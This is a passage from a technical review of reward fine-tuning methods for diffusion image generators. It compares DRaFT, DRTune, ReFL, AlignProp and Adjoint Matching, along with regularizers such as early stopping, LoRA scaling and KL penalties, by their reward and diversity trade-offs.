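DRaFT's ablation changes two things at once. A larger K includes more sampling steps in the training signal, and it also sends the gradient through more D matrices. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, separated them with a method called DRTune. It treats the denoiser's input as a constant at every step, so that

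x_{t−1} = (a_{t−1}/a_t)·x_t + b_t·ε_θ(sg(x_t), c, t),

where sg means that no gradient flows through x_t. Each D_s then becomes the number a_{s−1}/a_s. With DDIM, these numbers multiply to 1/a_{t−1}, and the term for step t becomes

−(σ_t/a_t − σ_{t−1}/a_{t−1})·(∂r/∂x_0)·(∂ε_θ/∂θ).

The leading factor in parentheses is how much the noise-to-signal ratio falls during that step. It is usually largest at the beginning of sampling, so early steps get the most weight, whereas DRaFT-K gives them none. Since the terms no longer depend on one another, DRTune can train a few equally spaced steps and skip the backward passes in between. This gradient is also biased, because it ignores how a change at one step alters the denoiser's later estimates.

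Wu and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose rapidly from about K = 15, and that adding the stop-gradient removed this growth. Backpropagation through all the steps failed to optimize the reward until they added the stop-gradient, and AlignProp then needed only about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward. This is good evidence that the D matrices caused much of the trouble with long backward passes, and that training the early steps does not in itself harm the reward.

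The table below compares methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after each trained for two hours on four GPUs. A lower asymmetry value means the image is closer to its mirror image. ReFL-10 and ReFL-20 differ in how early the one-step guess can come.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL-10 | 39.18 | 9.585 | 0.7512 |
| ReFL-20 | 39.43 | 9.911 | 0.7328 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 9.615 | 0.7648 |
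| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 8.317 | 0.7250 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 6.627 | 0.7840 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 10.360 | 0.0551 |

On HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score, the one-step methods beat DRaFT-10, and AlignProp came last. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' ordering, but equal training time favors methods with fast updates. Wu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method, 0.00002, one fiftieth of the rate in the AlignProp paper.

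The asymmetry column shows that only DRTune learned to make symmetrical pictures, so the choice of gradient can determine what a model learns. Symmetry depends on the overall layout, which the early steps largely settle, and a gradient from the last few steps seems poorly suited to changing it. AlignProp also failed, although its gradient reaches the early steps in some updates, through many D matrices.

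Shen and colleagues avoid the D matrices in a different way. Direct-Align leaves the network only a small amount of the known noise, Δσ, to remove, so the gradient is

−(Δσ/a_t)·(∂r/∂x̃_0)·(∂ε_θ/∂θ),

where x̃_0 is the recovered image. ReFL's gradient also goes through one pass of the denoiser, but it has the full noise level σ_t in place of Δσ, because its guess relies on the network for all of the noise.

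### Over-optimization at every truncation length

AlignProp and VADER both use truncation with the stated aim of preventing over-optimization, but one-step gradients over-optimize too. In the AlignProp paper's comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw over-optimization in ReFL after only 14 updates. In the equal-time comparison by Wu and colleagues, the one-step methods reached average aesthetic scores of 9.6 to 9.9 on a predictor trained on ratings from 1 to 10. Scores this high make it unlikely that a short backward pass keeps the reward within a safe range.

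DRTune's average of 10.36 is above the top of that scale. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an over-optimized model can get a very high aesthetic score while producing poor images, and that their method doesn't solve this. When they fine-tuned the larger model SDXL on HPSv2.1 with DRTune, they relied on early stopping. People preferred the fine-tuned model to SDXL in 69% of comparisons. The advantage was smallest for photographs, which Wu and colleagues suspect reflects a bias in the reward.

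*DiT-Air* (2025) describes fine-tuning an image generator on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. The training updated all the weights, used the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores, and stopped the gradient at step 25 of 50. Even with this truncation, HPSv2 gave some poor images very high scores, and the researchers added early stopping.

Very short backward passes might even encourage some artifacts. Shen and colleagues trained three FLUX models with Direct-Align and PickScore, one on the first 25% of sampling steps, one on the last 25%, and one on all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators looked at one image from each model and marked the worst if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They marked the model trained on the last steps much more often than the one trained on the first. The model trained on all steps also produced artifacts at a considerable rate.

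This comparison doesn't separate the effect of which sampling steps were trained from the effect of how far each run had optimized the reward. Training on the last steps may have raised PickScore faster, which may be why that model's images looked worse. The annotations also show which model was worst for each prompt, but not how good the other two were. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if confining the gradient to the last steps protected image quality.

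VADER discusses a form of collapse specific to video. Some of its rewards score each frame separately, so a video of identical frames could be optimal. Prabhudesai and colleagues didn't observe this collapse and suggest that pretraining regularizes the model enough to prevent it. They were looking at variety within a video, and frames could still differ from one another even if different seeds produced the same video.

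Other researchers have adopted truncation without testing its effect on variety. *Text2Stereo* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a stereo image generator with AlignProp and states that random truncation avoids mode collapse, but its ablations vary only the rewards and the number of prompts. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video model by backpropagating through the last K steps, citing memory use as the reason.

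The DRaFT and AlignProp ablations don't fill this gap, since neither measured diversity at matched reward. After the same number of updates, DRaFT-1 had a much higher HPSv2 score than full DRaFT, so it could have less variety only because it had moved further from the pretrained model. AlignProp's K = 1 run could keep more variety only because it had moved less. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues did measure diversity for DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-40 when comparing them with Adjoint Matching, but the two models differed in reward as well as truncation length.

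## Early stopping, LoRA scaling and weight decay: what ablations show

Early stopping and LoRA scaling keep a model close to its starting point. Both can be tuned using saved checkpoints from a single training run, whereas a KL penalty needs a new run for every value of β. Clark and colleagues compared both methods with a penalty modelled on the KL divergence.

### DRaFT's cross-reward test

"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" compares LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL-style term as ways to limit overfitting to the reward, and finds LoRA scaling the most effective. The experiments train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2, using the settings of the paper's large runs, and score the images with PickScore. If a run mainly exploits quirks of HPSv2, its PickScore should lag behind. The KL-style term in the loss is β_KL·‖ε_ft − ε_pre‖², where ε_ft and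 ε_pre are the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and pretrained models in the last denoising step.

The advantage of scaling over early stopping fits the earlier calculation for a reward that is steeper in some directions than in others. Early stopping keeps most of what a model learns first, while scaling shrinks everything it has learned. If the model learned HPSv2's quirks early, scaling would remove more of them than early stopping would. The learning-rate schedule may also explain the advantage. The rate fell with the square root of the number of updates, so the first 2,750 of the 10,000 updates account for half of the run's total step size. Evenly spaced checkpoints would offer few stopping points in that period.

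The defeat of the KL-style term says little about an exact KL penalty. For a sampler that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s_t at each step, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained sampling paths is

Σ_t E[ ‖μ_ft(x_t) − μ_pre(x_t)‖² ] / (2s_t²),

where μ is the average next image that each model would produce from x_t, and both models start from the same noise distribution. The KL divergence between the finished images can't exceed this sum. The DRaFT term corresponds to just one of its 50 parts, and that part may be one of the less informative ones. When Clark and colleagues switched LoRA on for only the last few sampling steps, the images barely changed.

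A penalty on the last step can also leave collapse almost unpenalized. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces the same realistic photograph of an otter from every seed. Just before the last step, x_1 is that photograph with a little noise, which the pretrained denoiser is good at removing. The two models therefore make nearly the same prediction, and the penalty is close to zero, even though the KL divergence from p_ref would be enormous. The penalty might still discourage textures that the pretrained denoiser would remove, but it does very little to keep the model's outputs varied.

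PickScore is also a limited measure of the outcome. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from the CLIP model OpenCLIP-H, so they may share some weaknesses. Average scores don't measure variety, so a generator that produced the same image for every seed would do well if both models scored it highly. The experiment therefore compares remedies for reward over-optimization but doesn't show which preserves more variety across seeds.

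### What longer training costs in variety

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured diversity at several points in DRaFT-1 training. They fine-tuned their own flow-matching model on ImageReward with 40,000 prompts and 40 images per update, so 1,000 updates make one pass through the prompts. They then sampled without added noise at different guidance weights w, where w = 0 means no guidance. The guided prediction is (1 + w)·v(x_t, c) − w·v(x_t), where v(x_t, c) is the network's prediction with the prompt and v(x_t) is its prediction without it. The table shows their DRaFT-1 results for models they also trained without sampling noise.

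| Guidance w | Updates | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.920 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.626 | 18.91 | 21.92 | 38.52 |
| 0 | 4,000 | 1.251 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.177 | 19.67 | 24.48 | 25.09 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.255 | 19.70 | 24.64 | 23.24 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1.296 | 19.68 | 24.71 | 21.54 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.604 | 19.09 | 21.69 | 25.92 |
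| 4 | 2,000 | 1.112 | 19.34 | 23.31 | 21.02 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1.151 | 19.36 | 23.29 | 19.53 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.172 | 19.30 | 23.20 | 18.45 |

At w = 4, training for 4,000 updates instead of 2,000 raised ImageReward by only 0.06, while diversity fell by 12%. PickScore and HPSv2, which weren't used in training, didn't improve, so stopping at 2,000 would have lost almost nothing on any of the three scores. The standard errors for the two diversity figures are 1.67 and 1.06, so the 12% drop alone could be chance. But diversity also fell at every checkpoint for w = 1, and the drop from 38.52 to 27.39 without guidance is several times its standard error.

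As training continues, each point of ImageReward gained comes with a larger loss of diversity. Without guidance, diversity fell by about 12 points per point of ImageReward over the first 1,000 updates, and by about 18 over the next 3,000. At w = 4, it fell by about 10 points per point of ImageReward between 1,000 and 2,000 updates, and by about 43 after that. Early stopping avoids the stage with the worst trade-off, but much of the loss happens earlier. Without guidance, 18 of the 29 points of diversity lost over the whole run were lost by the first checkpoint.

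Stopping after a fixed number of updates is also unreliable. At w = 4, the standard error of ImageReward was 0.395 after 1,000 updates and 0.040 after 4,000. With three runs per setting, a standard error of 0.395 implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 between runs, which is more than the gain from the next 3,000 updates. Stopping each run when it reaches a target reward would probably give more consistent models. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call early stopping a much more sensitive control than the reward weight in their own method.

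Guidance can reduce diversity as much as training does. After 4,000 updates, raising the guidance weight w from 0 to 4 lowered diversity from 27.39 to 18.45 and slightly lowered ImageReward. Comparisons of stopping points or LoRA scales therefore need to hold w fixed.

The same experiments include two checkpoints each for ReFL and DRaFT-40, which backpropagates through all 40 sampling steps. Without guidance, DRaFT-40's ImageReward rose from −0.097 to 0.424 between 500 and 1,500 updates, while its diversity fell from 46.35 to 36.53. ReFL's ImageReward rose from 0.330 to 0.709 between 1,500 and 6,000 updates, while its diversity fell from 39.51 to 32.69. Both lost 18 or 19 points of diversity per point of ImageReward gained, close to the rate for DRaFT-1 after its first checkpoint.

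These figures also allow a rough comparison of truncation lengths at similar reward, which the DRaFT and AlignProp ablations don't. DRaFT-1 after 1,000 updates had a higher ImageReward than DRaFT-40 after 1,500 (0.626 against 0.424) and slightly more diversity (38.52 against 36.53). The ranking reverses on HPSv2, where DRaFT-40 reached 24.06 with a diversity of 36.53, while DRaFT-1's diversity had fallen to 27.39 by the time it reached 24.37. Since there were three runs per method and the ranking depends on the score, these figures show no clear effect of truncation on diversity.

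### The LoRA scale as a mixture of two models

Early stopping and scaling both give models between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones, but scaling has a possible link to the tilted distribution. Let θ be the pretrained weights and Δ the trained change. If the network responds linearly to the change, then scaling it by α gives

ε_{θ+αΔ} ≈ (1 − α)·ε_ref + α·ε_ft,

where ε_ref and ε_ft are the noise predictions of the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. For a well-trained denoiser, −ε/σ_t is the score, meaning the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at step t. Averaging two scores gives the gradient of a weighted sum of log-densities, so the scaled model behaves at each noise level as if its density were proportional to

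p_ref,t(x)^(1−α)·p_ft,t(x)^α.

Now suppose the fine-tuned model were itself a tilted distribution, p_ft ∝ p_ref·exp(r/β). For clean images, the mixture would then be

p_ref^(1−α)·p_ft^α ∝ p_ref·exp(αr/β),

which is the tilted distribution for a KL weight of β/α. With α = 0.5, the user would get the model that training with twice the penalty should have produced. This would make the LoRA scale a substitute for β that anyone could adjust after training.

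The first obstacle is that DRaFT, AlignProp and reward-only ReFL don't train towards a tilted distribution. As long as rewards are finite, a tilted distribution never removes an image that p_ref can produce. If a fine-tuning run has lost some kinds of image entirely, p_ft is zero for them, and so is the product for any α above zero. An exact mixture would therefore not bring them back, even if the pretrained model still produces them. If they remain possible but very rare, the product restores only some of their probability.

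The second obstacle would remain even if p_ft were a tilted distribution. Adding noise to the product of two distributions doesn't give the product of their noisy versions. For the tilt with weight β/α, the correct score at step t is

∇log p_ref,t(x_t) + ∇log E[ exp(αr(x_0)/β) | x_t ],

where the average runs over the finished images that the pretrained model could make from x_t. Mixing the two models' scores gives

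∇log p_ref,t(x_t) + α·∇log E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ].

The mixed score has α outside the logarithm, while the correct score has it inside the exponential. If the possible rewards vary little compared with β, the mixed score exceeds the correct one by about α(1 − α)/(2β²) times the gradient of the rewards' variance. Mixing therefore steers sampling towards noisy images whose final reward is more uncertain. The error grows as β shrinks and disappears near the end of sampling, when x_t determines the image almost completely.

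These quantities can differ widely even for two Gaussians. Suppose p_ref and p_ft have mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, and α = 0.5. The product of the two densities, each raised to the power 0.5, has a variance of 1/(0.5 + 50), or about 0.02. Running DDIM in very small steps with the average of the two scores gives a variance of 0.01^0.5, or 0.1. Halving the weight change in the one-line generator from the Gaussian example gives a variance of about 0.30.

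As the fine-tuned variance goes to zero, so do the first two variances, but the third goes to 0.25. So if a model has collapsed completely across seeds, whether scaling restores any variety depends on how the network responds to half of a large weight change, which the linear approximation can't predict. Clark and colleagues show smooth transitions between the pretrained and fine-tuned images on HPSv2 and PickScore, but those models had not collapsed to a single image. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) studies a closer case. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a shortcut for backpropagating through sampling, reports that over-optimization reduced diversity, and shows images at several LoRA multipliers.

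Guidance complicates the interpretation further. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that it is generally unclear which distribution a guided model samples from, so the guided prediction isn't exactly the score of any known p_ref,t. DRaFT applies LoRA to the denoiser's feedforward and cross-attention layers, which also run without a prompt, so α changes the unconditional prediction too.

Combining LoRA weights trained on different rewards gives some evidence that their effects are roughly additive. Clark and colleagues added scaled versions of their PickScore and HPSv2 weights and got images that mixed the two styles. Prabhudesai and colleagues averaged weights trained for aesthetics with weights trained to make images compress well, and an equal mix gave the highest combined reward. In the idealized case, combining weights this way would tilt the model's distribution by a weighted sum of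 the rewards. Both tests show that blended weights produce usable images with a mix of properties, which is a much weaker result than matching that distribution.

### Mixing predictions at sampling time

Several recent methods mix the predictions of a base model and a tuned model without assuming that the network responds linearly to its weights. These methods run both models at each sampling step, while LoRA scaling runs only one.

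*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for changing β after training to each denoising step. Both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the mixed step is also Gaussian, with mean (1 − λ)·μ_ref + λ·μ_tuned, where λ plays the role of α. Since each mean is a linear function of the noise prediction, mixing the means amounts to mixing the predictions. The paper describes the step-by-step mixture as an approximation, because the exact mixture over finished images is intractable.

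They tested it on SDXL with six models trained at KL weights from 500 to 10,000. These weights are on the scale of their training loss, so they aren't comparable with the values of β in the small examples. They used each model to imitate every model trained with a stronger penalty, which gives 15 pairs. Over 500 prompts, the average PickScore of the imitation differed from that of the separately trained model by 0.00036 on average across the pairs, and by 0.0011 at most. The target scores averaged 0.2305 with a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the typical error was about a quarter of the standard deviation.

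This is good evidence that mixing can reproduce the average reward of a model trained with a stronger penalty. It doesn't show that the two models have the same distribution, since models can have the same average PickScore even if their samples differ greatly in variety. The starting models were also trained with a KL penalty, which makes it far more reasonable to assume that p_ft is a tilt than it would be for DRaFT.

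*Diffusion Blend* (2025) pursues the same goal with Stable Diffusion. It treats the sampling process of a KL-regularized model as the pretrained process plus a reward-dependent correction, and approximates that correction for a different KL weight. The method can also combine models trained on different rewards. A variant avoids the extra sampling time by adjusting the LoRA weights instead and, according to the paper, performs about as well. If this holds more widely, scaling the LoRA weights may work nearly as well as mixing predictions, at least for models trained with a KL penalty.

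A mixing weight above 1 extrapolates past the fine-tuned model, which in the idealized case corresponds to a lower KL weight than the one used in training. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) combines base and tuned predictions this way and reports better results than the fine-tuned models on tasks including aesthetics, text rendering and compressibility. The tuned models came from a range of reinforcement-learning and preference-training methods.

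Setting the mixing weight too high brings back reward over-optimization. When Manujith and colleagues raised λ above 1 on SDXL, the images eventually lost quality and showed artifacts like those of a model trained with too weak a penalty. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds the difference between the tuned and base versions of one model, multiplied by a strength w, to another model's predictions. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with w between 0 and 5, larger values continued to raise the measured reward after image quality had begun to fall. These results suggest that the mixing weight controls how strongly the reward shapes the images, but they don't show that lowering it undoes collapse in a model trained on reward alone.

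### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every trained weight slightly at each update. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the model's weights towards zero. With LoRA, the trainable matrices A and B hold only the change from the pretrained model, so shrinking them pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights. Clark and colleagues, who used a weight decay of 0.1 in all their runs, give this pull towards the pretrained model as the reason weight decay regularizes fine-tuning.

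Weight decay pulled the LoRA weights only weakly toward zero in the DRaFT runs. At each update, AdamW, as usually implemented, multiplies each weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. In the large runs, the learning rate started at 0.0002 and then fell, so over 10,000 updates decay alone would shrink the LoRA matrices A and B by about 4% each, and their product BA by about 7%. In the small runs, with 2,000 updates at a rate of 0.0004, BA would shrink by about 15%. Weights learned late in a run would shrink less. By comparison, the LoRA scale of 0.75 that Clark and colleagues chose for their published samples removes a quarter of the learned change.

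This agrees with their remark that weight decay slightly improved results but wasn't critical. It also explains why the aesthetic runs could collapse despite the decay. The decay was even weaker in the DRaFT-1 sweep by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, it would shrink a weight by less than 0.1% over 4,000 updates.

Much stronger weight decay might limit departure from the pretrained model, but unlike a KL penalty, it would penalize the size of the weight change regardless of its effect on the images. A small change that makes every seed produce the same picture would be penalized less than a large change that barely alters the distribution. In the Gaussian example, a squared penalty on the weight change gives the same models as LoRA scaling, with the same shortfall in variance. AdamW may not give those models, because it rescales each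 weight's gradient but not the decay.

### LoRA and its rank

LoRA restricts each layer's update BA to a small number of independent directions, set by the rank, which is the inner dimension of A and B. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 allows 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. The rank does not limit how far the weights can move in those directions.

Clark and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 8 for their small experiments and 32 for the large ones. The two groups also differ in prompts, batch size and length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank. But the aesthetic runs that ended in nearly identical images were small experiments, so a rank of 8 was enough for collapse across prompts and seeds. A lower rank could encourage a common style, since producing the same image for every prompt takes less capacity than producing a different one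 for each.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared LoRA with training the whole denoiser. After 100 epochs of AlignProp on HPSv2, the average reward had risen from 2.74 to 3.30 with LoRA and to 3.09 without it, so the gain without LoRA was 63% as large. If anything, LoRA helped the optimizer reach high-scoring images sooner in this experiment, the opposite of what we would expect from a strong implicit regularizer.

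The learning rate is a likely confounder in this comparison. Prabhudesai and colleagues used 0.001, which is common for LoRA but high for updating all the weights of a pretrained image model. They don't report tuning the rate separately for the full model. They also measured only the reward, so the LoRA model's higher score could have come with more or less variety. An experiment to test whether LoRA preserves variety would have to stop both versions at the same reward and compare samples from many seeds, ideally at several LoRA ranks.

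## Comparisons with methods built to reach the tilted distribution

Early stopping, truncation and LoRA scaling limit how far a model moves, but they don't target the tilted distribution. Several newer methods do, so they can be used to test how much variety a model can keep while its reward rises. Adding a KL penalty to the sampling process isn't enough to reach the tilted distribution, because the starting noise introduces a bias.

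### How the starting noise biases a KL penalty

The density of a finished image is intractable for a diffusion model, so methods usually apply the KL penalty to the sampling path. The penalty then compares two samplers that start from the same noise x_T. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues worked out the best model for this penalized objective. For each x_T, it tilts only the images that the pretrained sampler could make from that x_T:

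p(x_0 | x_T) = p_ref(x_0 | x_T)·exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

Z(x_T) = E_ref[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_T ]

The divisor Z(x_T) is large for starting noise that already leads to high-reward images. Averaging over the usual Gaussian noise gives

p(x_0) = p_ref(x_0)·exp(r(x_0)/β)·E_ref[ 1/Z(x_T) | x_0 ].

Without the last factor, this would be the tilted distribution. The factor is smaller for images that tend to come from favorable noise, so it cancels part of the tilt.

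Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B, and two images with rewards of 0 and 1. The pretrained model produces each image half the time overall. With β = 1, the tilted distribution would give the image with reward 1 a probability of 0.73.

| Pretrained sampler | Better image from A | Better image from B | Better image after penalized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fully determines the image | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
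| Noise partly determines the image | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Noise has no influence on the image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The first row covers noiseless samplers such as DDIM, where the penalty prevents any change. In the third row, the result is exactly the tilted distribution.

The bias isn't always equivalent to a larger β. In the earlier Gaussian example with p_ref = N(0, 1), a quadratic reward that peaks at m, and β = 1, the penalized optimum has mean m/3 and variance 0.56 if the starting noise accounts for half of the variance in the finished images. The tilt with the same mean has β = 2 and variance 0.67, so no β in the tilt formula gives the biased result.

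### The memoryless noise schedule

Uehara et al. and Tang deal with the bias by changing the distribution of the starting noise, which requires training a second model. During fine-tuning, Domingo-Enrich et al. instead make the finished image independent of the starting noise.

They use the fact that a pretrained model can produce the same distribution of images with different amounts of noise during sampling. Let τ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), and let y_τ be the sample at time τ. For a flow-matching model that learned from mixtures τ·image + (1 − τ)·noise, with a network that predicts the velocity v, the samplers are

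dy = [ v + (σ²/(2η))·(v − y/τ) ]·dτ + σ·dω, with η = (1 − τ)/τ.

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, which can vary with τ, and ω is Brownian motion. The second term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so every σ gives the same distribution of samples at each τ. With σ = 0, the starting noise determines the image. With σ² = 2η, the added noise is extremely strong near τ = 0 and falls to zero near τ = 1, which removes the influence of y_0 before the image forms. Z(x_T) is then the same for every x_T, so the bias factor is constant and the penalized optimum is the tilted distribution.

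Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call σ² = 2η the memoryless noise schedule. Some noisier schedules also make the final sample independent of the starting noise. But they prove that fine-tuning must use σ² = 2η for users to be able to sample from the tilted distribution afterwards at any noise level, including zero. For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule corresponds to the older DDPM sampler.

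In a one-dimensional flow-matching model, fine-tuning with a constant noise level gave distributions that visibly differed from the tilted distribution, while fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule reproduced it. This example confirms the theory where training is easy, but it can't show how close a large image model will get to the tilted distribution.

### Adjoint Matching as a regression problem

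The memoryless schedule fixes the objective, but optimizing it requires a separate algorithm. Adjoint Matching does this by regression. For a flow-matching model and a reward multiplied by λ, corresponding to 1/β, one update goes as follows.

1. Sample images from the current model with memoryless noise, and store the path y_τ.
2. Compute g_1 = λ∇r(y_1), the scaled gradient of the reward at the finished image.
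3. Carry g back towards the starting noise through the pretrained model, using g_{τ−h} = g_τ + h·g_τᵀ∇(2v_ref − y_τ/τ), where h is the step size.
4. Treat the path and g as constants, and adjust the weights θ to reduce the sum over τ of ‖(2/σ)·(v_θ − v_ref) − σ·g_τ‖².

The squared error at a step is zero when v_θ = v_ref + (σ²/2)·g_τ, so the reward gradient determines how far the model should depart from the pretrained velocity. In DRaFT, the gradient determines only the direction of the next update, and training keeps adding updates that raise the reward.

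A model that has collapsed to one image at a peak of the reward can stay there under DRaFT, because the update is zero. Adjoint Matching's g is also zero there, but its loss then becomes the squared difference from the pretrained velocity, which moves the model back towards p_ref.

An exact derivative of the penalized objective would carry g back through the current model and add the penalty's gradient at each step. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these extra terms average to zero at the optimum, and drop them to save computation and reduce the variance of the updates. They prove that the resulting loss has only one critical point, the model that samples from the tilted distribution. As with Beyler and Bach's method, the guarantee doesn't extend to a network with finitely many weights.

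### DRaFT, ReFL and Adjoint Matching on one base model

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the methods on the flow-matching model from the DRaFT-1 runs described earlier, again training on ImageReward. They ran each method three times and tested each run on 1,000 prompts. They gave the methods roughly equal time instead of equal numbers of updates, and the runs in the table below took about 39 to 48 hours on two GPUs. The table shows results for images sampled without added noise. DRaFT and ReFL also trained without noise, while Adjoint Matching trained with the memoryless schedule.

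| Method | Updates | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | −0.920 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 4,000 | 1.251 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| ReFL | 6,000 | 0.709 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-40 | 1,500 | 0.424 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.454 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.671 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 1,000 | 0.778 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

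DRaFT-1 lost about half of the pretrained model's diversity, more than DRaFT-40, but its ImageReward was also 0.83 higher.

Adjoint Matching also lost between 24% and 34% of its variety, depending on λ. Some loss is compatible with reaching the tilted distribution, because tilting also shifts probability towards high-reward images.

The DreamSim results partly hold when diversity is measured with CLIP features instead. The pretrained model scored 30.29, DRaFT-1 16.76, ReFL 18.39 and DRaFT-40 20.99. Adjoint Matching ranged from 22.76 at the smallest λ to 20.34 at the largest, so its most strongly rewarded model was no more diverse than DRaFT-40.

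Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained all the models with 40 sampling steps. When they sampled with only 10, Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 scored about the same on everything except diversity, where Adjoint Matching still did clearly better. Its lead over DRaFT-1 grew with 100 or 200 steps.

### Trade-off curves and matched rewards

The final models can't be ranked by diversity alone because their rewards differ so much. A fair comparison requires evaluating each method across a range of settings to see which has more diversity at the same reward.

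Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drew such curves for Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1, varying λ for the first and the number of updates for the second. The axes were DreamSim diversity, HPSv2 and ClipScore (the CLIP similarity between image and prompt). They found that Adjoint Matching had better trade-offs than DRaFT-1 overall. The curves are better evidence than the final scores because they give DRaFT-1 the benefit of early stopping. But they omit ReFL, DRaFT-40 and LoRA scaling, and they don't use ImageReward, the score the models were trained on.

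The published checkpoints can also be roughly compared on ImageReward. Adjoint Matching with λ = 1,000 had about the same ImageReward as DRaFT-40 and scored 6.6 points higher on diversity. With λ = 2,500, it was close to ReFL on ImageReward and scored 7.2 points higher on diversity. The diversity gaps are roughly three times their standard errors, although those errors are crude estimates from only three runs.

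The advantage disappears against DRaFT-1 stopped after 1,000 updates. That model had an ImageReward of 0.626 and a diversity of 38.52, compared with 0.671 and 39.88 for Adjoint Matching with λ = 2,500. A second pair of models, both trained and sampled with memoryless noise, gives the same result:

| Method | Training time (seconds) | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
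| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | 35,000 | 0.913 | 19.16 | 23.63 | 35.21 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 156,000 | 0.882 | 19.50 | 24.95 | 34.50 |

At similar ImageReward, the early-stopped DRaFT-1 model produced images as varied as the Adjoint Matching model's and took less than a quarter of the time to train. Adjoint Matching did better on PickScore and HPSv2, which neither method trained on. This helps explain its lead in the trade-off curves. With λ = 1,000 and memoryless noise, Adjoint Matching reached an HPSv2 score of 24.12 and a diversity of 40.89, both higher than the early-stopped DRaFT-1 model's.

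On this evidence, early stopping preserved about as much variety per unit of training reward as Adjoint Matching did, but more of Adjoint Matching's gain carried over to other reward models.

### How close the Adjoint Matching runs came to the tilt

Adjoint Matching's models were probably still some way from the tilted distribution. The smallest λ, 1,000, corresponds to β = 0.001, where a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of e^100. Gaps between ordinary images are often much larger, so the exact tilt at any of the λ settings should put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring images that the pretrained model can produce. The models' average scores of 0.45 to 0.78 seem too low for that, since DRaFT-1 reached 1.25 on the same base model.

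The checkpoints also suggest that training was incomplete. With λ = 12,500, ImageReward rose from 0.224 after 250 updates to 0.778 after 1,000, while diversity fell from 44.62 to 37.24. The final values therefore depend on both λ and when the runs stopped.

The optimizer may also have weakened the effect of λ. At the start of training, v_θ equals v_ref, so a larger λ multiplies the gradient of the loss without changing its direction. Adam largely cancels this scaling, so early updates should be similar for every λ. This could help explain why a 12.5-fold increase in λ lowered diversity by only 6 points. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe their method as stable across values of λ, but some of that stability may come from stopping every run at the same point.

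The implementation differs from the theory in other ways. To get a useful signal from the last sampling steps, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues cap the loss at each step. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps fall below the cap, and the others contribute no gradient. They also add slightly more noise near the end of sampling than in the memoryless schedule, because this made fine-tuning substantially faster. The comparison therefore tests a practical method designed to reach the tilted distribution, and does not show how much variety the exact tilted distribution would keep.

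### Adding a KL penalty to full backpropagation

The same experiments include a more direct test of the KL penalty, which DRaFT lacks. The discrete adjoint method differentiates the KL-penalized objective through every sampling step, much as DRaFT-40 differentiates the reward alone. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran it with λ = 12,500 and memoryless noise.

| Model, sampled with memoryless noise | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
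|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −1.384 | 16.19 | 53.60 |
| DRaFT-40, 1,500 updates | −0.560 | 19.98 | 41.98 |
| Discrete adjoint, 1,000 updates | −0.557 | 20.04 | 54.90 |

The two fine-tuned models match closely on ImageReward and HPSv2, but DRaFT-40 lost 12 points of diversity, while the penalized version lost none. The evidence that the KL penalty caused the whole difference has several weaknesses. The discrete adjoint was unstable at the shared learning rate, so it was trained at half that rate. Both models also improved only modestly, and DRaFT-40 did much better when trained without noise.

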